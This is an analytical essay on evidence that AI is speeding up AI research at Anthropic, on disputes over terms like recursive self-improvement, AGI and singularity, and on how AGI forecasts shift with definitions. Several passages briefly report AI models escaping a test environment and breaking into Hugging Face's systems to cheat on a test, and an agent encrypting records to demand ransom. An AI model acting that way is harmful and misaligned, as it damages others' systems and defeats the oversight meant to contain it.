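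An earlier disagreement shows why outside access matters. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, a level that has consequences under the company's own safety policy. METR also read a private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, according to Rodriguez. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

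METR is not fully independent, however. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes donations and refuses payment from AI companies, but accepts free use of their models for its work. Mother Jones notes that METR also depends on companies to give it access, and that critics doubt whether a group in that position can hold Anthropic to account. Still, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic shortly before the company's shares went on sale. That counts in METR's favour, but it doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

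### How large is the acceleration?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the test scores support a smaller speedup. Mythos, a model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors did, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A single straight line drawn through the scores before and after a jump will be too steep. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before, according to Rodriguez.

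The pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and reached a view between Ord's and METR's. The data fit a jump at Mythos quite well if the slope after it is also 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argues against a jump that leaves the slope unchanged. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still believe in a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that hard to believe, but nobody outside the company can test them.

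METR measured Anthropic against its own past, and when it included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with other companies. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already found, which would produce the same acceleration without any help from AI. METR itself lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

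| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 times | Anthropic's models, with the newest unreleased ones |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 technical card | 1.7 times | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones |
| dprkay | 1.63 times | A jump at Mythos and a steeper slope after it |
| Ord | 1.4 times | A one-off jump at Mythos |
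| METR, all developers | 1.4 times | Other companies' models as well |
| METR, range of alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different statistical methods, tests and models |

All of these estimates are above 1, so the critics mostly disagree with METR about how much progress sped up, not whether it did. The difference is still important, because a year at 1.4 times the old pace brings about five extra months of progress, while a year at 1.9 times brings nearly eleven.

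Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR, but it means the argument rests on material that others can't examine. Someone who trusts METR's judgment can reasonably believe in a doubling, but the published scores alone give good grounds for saying "faster than before" and much weaker grounds for any particular number.

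METR's result has some independent support. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine whether Anthropic was merely catching up. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, also decided that he had been wrong, but he was responding to METR's report, not to separate evidence.

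### Progress on what?

Every number in the table depends on tests that are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's own warning that the acceleration might not extend to messy tasks, which are harder to define and therefore to grade. Companies can train a model on problems with checkable answers by rewarding it for each correct one, but they can't as easily use this method to train it to decide whether a project is worth starting.

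Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original capabilities index, looked for an earlier acceleration across the industry and found one in three of its four measures. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed steady progress. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not been training their models for such conditions. If so, the other three measures partly reflect what companies chose to work on.

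An index's results also depend on which tests it includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and other tasks in which a model acts on its own, while Epoch's relies more on difficult mathematics. He prefers Anthropic's here because coding matters more to a feedback loop in AI research. That emphasis would make it a better guide than Epoch's to whether AI can help build AI, but a worse guide to whether AI is becoming more capable in general.

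METR points out that tests can also hide progress. Mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun to produce work on famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test can't measure an ability that its questions don't cover. So the emphasis on checkable tasks makes the estimate less certain, but doesn't show that it is too high.

### Did AI cause it?

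A doubling in the pace of progress would not by itself show that AI was responsible. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. Nobody credits coding agents for that, because they were not good enough yet. The usual explanation is reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding correct answers after a long chain of written reasoning. Epoch dates the earlier acceleration to the same period, although it notes that several related changes happened within a few months of one another.

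Anthropic's models did not start improving faster in 2024. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that their speedup in late 2025 may be the same change that another company went through a year earlier. Each company would have doubled its pace once, for the same reason. If AI's help had then doubled Anthropic's pace again, its models should by now be improving about four times as fast as they did originally, and the scores don't show that.

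This objection is serious because it explains the timing as well as METR's account does. Claude became able to code for hours at about the time the line steepened, but better training could have caused both. Such training would make Claude a better programmer and raise its test scores whether or not anyone at Anthropic used Claude for research.

This objection weakens METR's position less than it first appears to, because METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies only to October 2026. In the public scores, nostalgebraist finds a sudden change of slope followed by a roughly straight line. If AI's contribution has grown over the past year while the total pace has stayed about the same, the contribution of other causes must have shrunk at about the same rate. That could happen, since the first gains from a new training method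 are often the easiest, but it would be a coincidence, and the evidence that might explain it is not public. METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. If the total pace has risen too, the other causes need not have shrunk at the same rate.

Increased spending is another possible cause. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on researchers, data and small experiments. Naam notes that the economists' analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI.

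METR may have good answers to these objections. Its researchers saw the staff numbers, how much progress Anthropic attributed to particular people, and data on the efficiency of training methods, which would all help separate the possible causes. In the public version, the claim that models are improving faster has better support than the claim that AI is the main reason.

### Assistance and autonomy

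If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, AI is making AI research much faster, but people are still doing the research with its help. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, not by making contributions entirely on its own. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

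Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave much the same account in an essay on 30 November. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which harshly criticizes his motives, he thinks no AI can do the whole job of building the next one yet, but one might be able to soon.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors tested how well AI agents do research without human help. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the resulting research and rejected both results. The experimenters repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

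The experiment covered only two cases, and people who have spent months on a question may harshly judge an answer that differs from their own. Anthropic also has stronger models now. Even so, the result fits well with METR's account. An agent that can do the engineering but not the rest of the research is extremely useful to a scientist who can do the rest, and may help her work much faster. Without her, the same agent may produce a lot of competent work that no expert would accept.

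The best figure for how far this is changing is Anthropic's own index of how much research and development on models Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Claude can "lead" a task that a person prompts and supervises, so the index could reach 100% while people still wrote every prompt. It measures how much of a given task people hand over, not whether the work could continue without them.

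In a self-sustaining loop, scores would keep rising faster and faster, so a single doubling in pace is not enough to show one. If coding agents made research twice as fast but then gave no further speedup, the scores would follow a steeper straight line, which is roughly what the public scores have done since late 2025.

Cotra (2026) works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. METR looked for limits that might prevent this, including shortages of data, ideas and computing power, and found none that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It said its view of these limits had changed several times during the 11 weeks as more information arrived, so it was not confident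 it had found them all.

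## Do arguments about AI slide from one claim to another?

Cotra says that her extrapolation to superintelligence depends on the acceleration compounding. Critics complain that other people leave out such conditions and rely on an ambiguous word instead. Some accuse them of equivocation, which means changing a word's meaning within a single argument. Others accuse them of a motte-and-bailey, which means retreating to a weaker claim when challenged and returning to the stronger one afterwards. Still others say that companies deliberately keep words like "AGI" vague because vagueness brings in money and influence. These charges often appear together, but one can be true of a speaker without the others being true.

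### What the critics say

Salvaggio accepts that training on checkable tasks has made models much better at writing code, but says it doesn't follow that they are advancing in the other ways needed to drive their own exponential improvement. He is objecting to a gap in the reasoning, which is close to, but not quite, a charge of equivocation. A speaker would be equivocating if they bridged that gap with a word like "improvement", using it to mean both models' better scores on coding tests and their growing ability to improve themselves.

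Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that people now apply the term whenever AI automates AI research, which is much broader than Yudkowsky's original meaning. Lermen thinks some of the key consequences differ between the two meanings. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports a similar complaint, that the industry uses one name for both improvement directed by people and improvement directed by the AI itself. It adds that people promoting a company and people warning about the speed of AI both use the term in whatever way suits them.

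The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes something like a motte-and-bailey. It writes that today's models make AGI seem more tangible to policymakers and the public, while the models' persistent limitations supposedly don't count against AGI because AGI will be a wholly new paradigm. Anyone who made both arguments would be treating chatbots' successes as evidence about AGI but not their failures. But AI Now is describing the discussion as a whole and doesn't show one person making both arguments. Two people who each made one of them would simply be disagreeing.

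AI Now's main complaint is that AGI serves as "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed data centres' effect on the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change. AI Now takes him to imply that AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so we should build more data centres. "AGI" here has to mean a system that can do what governments have failed to do for decades, and evidence that AI will soon match an office worker would not show that such a system is near.

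Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps executives avoid accountability while they collect investment and public money. They say that definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. One of their examples is Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said that he had no one-sentence definition. But they also cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by $100 billion in profit. They admit that this is much better defined, and it shows that a precise definition can be just as convenient for a company as a vague one.

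In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) gives the most developed theory of why vague promises help the people who make them. Ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon see whether the product works. "Deep hype" consists of promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time, which almost nobody can check now. A broad promise also attracts investors with different hopes, and its makers can revise it after a disappointment. By contrast, he argues, a narrowly defined technology such as insulin is harder to rescue if it fails.

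This explains how a vague term could be profitable, but it doesn't show that anyone made it vague for that reason. The paper is theoretical and relies on public statements by leading figures in AGI. It assumes from the outset that people use hype deliberately, so it can't prove that they do. Bender and Hanna, in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, call claims that AI is conscious a sales tactic, but they concede that some of AGI's wealthy backers are true believers. Those backers could use a vague term without intending to mislead anyone.

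### From code to superintelligence

The following argument is a composite, not a quotation from anyone:

1. AI writes most of a laboratory's code.
2. So AI builds AI.
3. AI building AI is recursive self-improvement.
4. Recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence.

The table shows what happens to each later step when "builds" keeps one meaning throughout.

| Meaning of "builds" | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
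|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that people ask for | Follows from step 1 | True only if any contribution by AI counts | Unsupported, since nearly every technology contributes to its own improvement |
| Does much of the research under human direction | Needs evidence that the code speeds up research | True in Clark's "prosaic" sense | Holds only if the gains compound and extend well beyond AI research |
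| Designs and develops its successor alone | Doesn't follow, since people may still choose the problems and judge the results | True by Anthropic's definition | Holds only if improvements don't get harder to find too quickly, and extend beyond AI research |

The argument needs further evidence to get from step 1 to step 4, whichever of the three meanings it uses. It sounds convincing if "builds" changes from writing code in step 2 to designing a successor in step 3. A listener can check for this change by replacing "builds" with a description of what the AI does. "AI writes code that engineers ask for, and that is recursive self-improvement in the sense that leads to superintelligence" is much less persuasive.

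The separate problem with step 4 is that it turns a possibility into a certainty. In the passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that Cunningham reproduces, an AI designs an improved version of itself, and the process "might continue long enough" to cause an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability an AI gets by putting its existing ability into better hardware or algorithms. Self-improvement can be recursive whether those returns are high or low.

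Someone making this argument can avoid relying on an ambiguous word by stating the missing steps, though the argument may still be wrong. In the full version, AI writes most of the code, which makes research faster. Faster research produces AI that can do the rest of the work. That AI keeps finding improvements quickly enough to sustain the process, and the improvements extend to nearly all intellectual work. Someone who thought each of these four steps was 80% likely, given the earlier ones, would give the conclusion about a 41% chance. The 80% is only an example, but people who make the argument can supply their own estimates, and critics can say which are too high.

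### Altman and the singularity

Altman has talked about self-improving AI for years, so his statements are a good test of whether a prominent speaker slides between claims. According to the LessWrong post *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement*, he called the prospect of recursive self-improvement "really scary" in Nate Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge* and said that OpenAI wasn't pursuing it. Lermen reports that it has since become OpenAI's stated goal. OpenAI's policy seems to have changed, though the meaning of the term may have changed too.

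Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Later in the essay, he called the use of AI tools to build better AI only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, not the autonomous kind. The two claims are compatible because "takeoff" can mean a continuous acceleration across a large firm or the whole economy, as well as a sudden breakthrough by a small group. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called the continuous kind a "slow takeoff" in 2018. Altman presumably had something like it in mind, since he described progress as "one smooth curve".

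Some press coverage slid from one claim to another. Fortune (2025) explained that Altman was talking about researchers using AI to develop better AI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *The Takeoff Has Started* attributed to him the claim that AI was already rewriting its own code, but the article quoted him saying something quite different. A reader who saw only the headline could reasonably but wrongly accuse Altman of exaggerating.

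Sam Altman said on the Relentless podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk had posted much the same thing on X on 22 July. A few days before the podcast, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

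The July remark is consistent with the essay if "singularity" has Altman's own meaning, because the essay says that the singularity "happens bit by bit" as each wonder becomes routine. Shivam calls the remark a claim about a word, not a new capability. But many listeners know the word from Vinge or Kurzweil, who meant a break after which nobody can predict the future, so they may well think they have heard a much more dramatic claim.

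Altman's gentler meaning also makes the claim hard to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that anyone who adopts it could treat each new capability as further evidence that the transformation has arrived. It isn't clear what would count as evidence that it hasn't. Marcus complains, in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that none of the executives who make such claims has defined the term. This is a little unfair to Altman, who did describe what he meant, but his description of gradual change can't be used to tell when the singularity begins.

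Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been met. He pointed out that a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If that is still in the future, a process in which machines do all the research can hardly have begun. This is strong evidence against the singularity in the older sense, but weaker evidence about what Altman believes, because he may have been using the word in his own sense.

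Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He thinks current systems can't keep learning, and he compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also said that entering the singularity might be like falling past a black hole's event horizon, which the person falling wouldn't notice. If so, people inside couldn't easily tell whether Altman was right, which is a reason to doubt both a confident "yes" and a confident "no".

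Other leaders used these terms differently. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity" and described current agents as a dress rehearsal. Huang, who had said AGI was here, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". His positions are compatible, since a machine could match people without setting off an unpredictable transformation. But someone who treats "AGI" and "the singularity" as synonyms would think he had contradicted himself.

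In August Altman said that the industry, himself included, had been too ambitious about timelines and that the economy had more inertia than he had expected, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He was talking about how quickly AI changes the economy, which can be slow even if AI improves quickly, because businesses may take time to adopt it. So the comment doesn't show that he retreated from the singularity claim he had made a few weeks earlier, in July. He also didn't say that he had meant something weaker by that claim. To show a motte-and-bailey, a critic would need to find him giving up the claim when pressed, then making it again later.

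### When a company states the gap

The title of Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, could suggest that the process is already under way. The second paragraph says "We are not there yet" and adds that the outcome isn't inevitable. The essay is a poor example of a motte-and-bailey because the bold title and the modest statement are on the same page. It also identifies judgment in choosing goals as what is missing, and considers the possibility that the trends will flatten, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely.

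It then tries to use evidence to connect coding with judgment. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

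Anthropic also took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers, and the company doesn't claim that it does. The rise between models is some evidence that judgment is improving, and the composite argument leaves out evidence of this kind.

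The essay seems to go too far when Anthropic says that a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgment. The limit in Kwa's example of the engineer applies here too. Once AI does everything except set directions, better AI can't raise a researcher's output any further unless it also helps set directions. The conservative reading therefore supports only a large gain that eventually stops, although "compounding" suggests that the gains continue.

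An article also called *RSI is the new AGI*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school and found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay. If he is right, showing that the essay is partly marketing does not show that the beliefs in it are insincere.

### Forecasts, destinations and motives

People who expect rapid progress can reasonably answer the charge of equivocation by saying that they are making a forecast. METR's researchers say they care about recursive self-improvement because they want to predict what AI will be able to do and whether progress will accelerate. Someone who says that a five-year trend will probably continue for two more years may be wrong, but they haven't changed the meaning of any word.

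Salvaggio gives an example from November 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of months away. Patel also predicted that this would lead, by 2030 or earlier, to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Salvaggio has reasons to doubt the large jump from AI research to every field, but Patel says which abilities he means and when he expects them, so their disagreement is about the future.

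The reply works only if the forecast is about the same quantity as the trend. AI's share of a company's code can rise from 80% to 100%, but even at 100% it doesn't measure how many research decisions AI makes. Someone who extrapolates that share to predict a machine that designs its own successor is forecasting a different quantity from the one in the trend.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the vagueness of "AGI" by comparing it to a driver's destination, the San Francisco Bay Area. The area has no sharp edge, but this matters only when you arrive. A driver leaving Chicago can tell that she is getting closer without deciding whether some outlying town counts as part of it. Similarly, people can prepare for much more capable AI without agreeing on exactly when it becomes AGI.

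This is a sensible defence of forecasts, but not of claims that AGI is already here, such as Huang's "AGI has arrived" and Altman's July remark. The meaning of those claims depends on where the boundary is. The comparison also assumes that everyone has roughly the same destination. Systems moving quickly towards OpenAI's economic definition of AGI may be moving slowly towards Chollet's, which requires efficient learning. In that case, forecasters have to say which definition they mean, even when AGI is still a long way off.

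Another reply is that Altman and Amodei would benefit if investors believed their products were about to transform the world. Critics often mention this as if it settled the matter, but a claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that AI leaders may have self-serving reasons for their calls to slow AI down, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

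Motive matters when we have to take someone's word for something. Much of METR's evidence about Anthropic is secret, for example, so we are relying on the honesty and judgment of the people who saw it, and it is reasonable to ask what they stand to gain. A company's reasons for boasting about a model are irrelevant if outsiders can test the model themselves.

The history of an idea doesn't refute it either. Bender and Hanna argue that the project of measuring general intelligence has racist roots. They report that Microsoft's 2023 paper on "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement defending *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and race. When they told the researchers about this, the researchers removed the citation and the definition. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of a single scale for ranking people, but it doesn't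 show what GPT-4 could do. The episode is better evidence that the paper's claim about general intelligence was vague, since the paper kept the claim without the definition.

### Do sceptics do the same?

Sceptics also use words that can change meaning, most obviously "intelligence". In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do very little else. It was reasonable to conclude that chess requires less general intelligence than people had thought. But it would be unreasonable to say the same of every task a machine masters, using "intelligence" to mean performance when predicting that the machine will fail and some hidden inner quality once it has succeeded.

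Hanna and Bender's essay contains a smaller slide of this kind. They describe chatbots as proficient at "one thing", predicting words from other words, and object to the idea that such programs could do important social and economic work. Although predicting words is a single training task, doing it well requires the broad learning that Musser describes, so it involves more than one ability. They may be right that chatbots won't solve homelessness, but that doesn't follow from chatbots being trained on one task.

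The verb "create" is similarly ambiguous. AI Now cites scholars who argue that large models can't create, only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. AlphaEvolve's faster ways of multiplying matrices are a counterexample if "create" means producing something new and useful. The word could instead mean creating without drawing on earlier human work, but few people could do that.

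Arguments that AI is "just a tool" can also slide from one claim to another. After the Hugging Face break-in, several experts said it didn't show a machine with its own goals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called it reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group said the models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. These are good objections to the claim that the singularity had arrived, but neither man said the break-in was harmless.

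Someone who says AI is just a tool, so there is nothing to worry about, has moved from "it has no goals of its own" to "it can't do much damage". Shivam reports that Hugging Face found about 17,600 separate actions over several days in an attack by AI models, and that the models changed tactics whenever something blocked them. The attack was aimed only at a better test score, but that makes little difference to the owner of the damaged systems. In another case, the security firm Sysdig found that an AI agent had encrypted more than 1,300 of a company's records and demanded a ransom, without a human operating it. That risk doesn't depend on whether the agent is intelligent or recursively self-improving.

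The reassurance that people can always switch AI off is similarly ambiguous. Marcus says that "we can" do so if we want to, but adds that mainly greed stops us, which removes most of the reassurance.

Sceptics sometimes also treat the failures of current systems as proof of what future systems can't do. AI Now cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That was a fair answer to executives who said AGI was only months away. But the result concerned the approaches of the time, so it doesn't show that AGI is impossible or even distant.

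Salvaggio argues more carefully from a failure, an experiment by Kirgis and co-authors in which AI agents did the engineering for two research papers but failed at the research. He adds that the agents kept pursuing approaches that plainly weren't working. He anticipates the reply that this is only a failure of existing models, which nobody has claimed can recursively improve themselves. The experiment alone doesn't refute that reply, but his account of training gives a reason why the weakness might last. If models improve mainly where a computer can check the answer, they may keep getting better at code without getting better at choosing a research question.

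Anthropic expects the opposite. It suggests that AI may eventually acquire research judgment, just as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. Both sides are predicting from a past pattern, and neither is using a word in two senses. The better forecast will be the one whose pattern has the more reliable cause, and Salvaggio at least gives a cause. But his explanation doesn't rule out that developers will find ways to train judgment too.

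### AI as a normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a careful alternative to the story of rapid takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, over decades. They present their view as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

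Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method and using it. A new AI method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Hospitals and other institutions where mistakes are dangerous have good reasons to move slowly. Much better models could therefore appear every few months while the economy changes far more slowly. Altman agreed with them on this point in his August comment about inertia.

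Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful concept. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and think people can keep control of powerful systems through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They take accidents, misuse and growing inequality seriously, and want governments to make society more resilient. Their view that AI is a normal technology is therefore very different from the view that AI is just a tool and nobody needs to worry about it.

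The word "normal" could still lead someone to slide from observing that AI behaves like a normal technology today to concluding that it always will. Concluding from today's coding agents that machines will soon build their own successors would be the same mistake in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the first mistake by separating the description from the prediction and giving reasons for each. Their argument is strongest for the wider economy and weaker inside an AI laboratory, where the people who invent a method can start using it the same day. If a self-sustaining loop is possible, it could begin there before hospitals or factories adopt the technology.

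In a related essay, the pair argue that AGI isn't a milestone, because no threshold of ability will suddenly bring large economic effects. If they are right, Irving's driver never reaches a border. The vagueness of "AGI" would then do little harm to forecasts, but we would learn very little from an announcement that AGI had arrived.

### Which charge does the record support?

There is good evidence of equivocation, but mainly in short statements and retellings. A headline reversed the meaning of a qualified sentence by Altman, and his July remark used a famous word in a sense that many listeners wouldn't expect. Anthropic's essay and Altman's own both distinguish AI tools from autonomous self-improvement, so a critic who accuses them of confusing the two has probably not read enough of them. The evidence for a motte-and-bailey is much weaker, because neither Altman's statements nor Anthropic's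 essay retreats to a more modest claim when challenged and later returns to the bolder one.

It is harder to rule out that companies keep these terms vague on purpose. They benefit when investors interpret the terms generously, and they have had years to agree on clearer ones. But researchers with no financial stake also disagree about what AGI means, and several of the vaguest definitions are older than the industry. Internal messages showing that a company rejected a clear definition because it would hurt fundraising would support the charge, but critics haven't produced any.

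## How much do forecasts change with the definition?

In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all of people's work better than people can. Researchers asked about tasks gave a 50% chance of this by 2042, while those asked about occupations gave the same chance by 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, covered the results when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Either date could appear in a headline as the year when researchers expect human-level AI.

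Differences between forecasts are rarely this easy to trace to the wording, because most published dates come from different people who answered different questions at different times.

### What has to happen by each date

Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. Both require a single "unified" system. According to the text Matuschak reproduces in his public notes, this means the system can't be cobbled together from parts specialised for each test.

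The easier question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It has four conditions, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises:

- The system passes for a person in typed conversation, to the standard of the silver Loebner Prize, part of an old chatbot contest.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, questions that test whether a reader knows what a word like "it" refers to in a sentence.
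- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages.
- It explores all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, after less than 100 hours of play.

In a copy of the Metaculus question list from 26 July 2026, the median forecast was 23 August 2028, four months later than the median forecast in April.

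Ethan Mollick thought in February 2026 that AI had already met every condition except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). The question requires one system to meet all four conditions, and he credited a different model with each of the other three, but the newest of those models could probably have passed the older ones' tests too. If he is right, August 2028 is mainly a forecast of when someone will show a general-purpose model finishing an old video game, and we can learn very little about jobs from it.

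The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also has four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify it as a machine and can send pictures and audio. With a suitable robot body, it must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Hendrycks and others, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. A public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a vote by the question's author and two AI experts would settle the question.

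The median for this question was October 2032 in the July 2026 copy, three months later than it had been a year earlier, despite rapid progress in AI over that year. The model car may be part of the reason, since better coding agents don't make robots more dexterous, but the median alone can't show this.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone from AI research instead. Its "automated coder" could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. In April 2026, two of the group's forecasters gave median forecasts of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for its arrival. An automated coder would not need to choose research questions, so it could exist before recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense, and it could fall short of most definitions of AGI.

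The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the institute's survey from April and May 2026, reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

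Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The median date on that assumption is 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The experts' conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers, but without the assumption, the same answers put the 50% date seven years later.

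The institute also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take ten more years to agree should answer 2045. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it had presented a question of this type. The definition also varies within the 2026 article. A footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

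| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures, "automated coder" | AI can replace a leading AI company's coding staff | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
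| AI Impacts, all tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |

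### Definition or opinion?

A stricter definition doesn't always have a later date in the table. AI Impacts' question about tasks sets a stricter standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's in several ways, yet its date is eight years earlier. It includes physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, and the machines have to be cheaper than people, while the institute lets them cost up to five times as much. The institute also requires a product on sale and a panel that agrees about it, which could add some years. The rest of the difference may come from who answered, when they answered and how each group asked.

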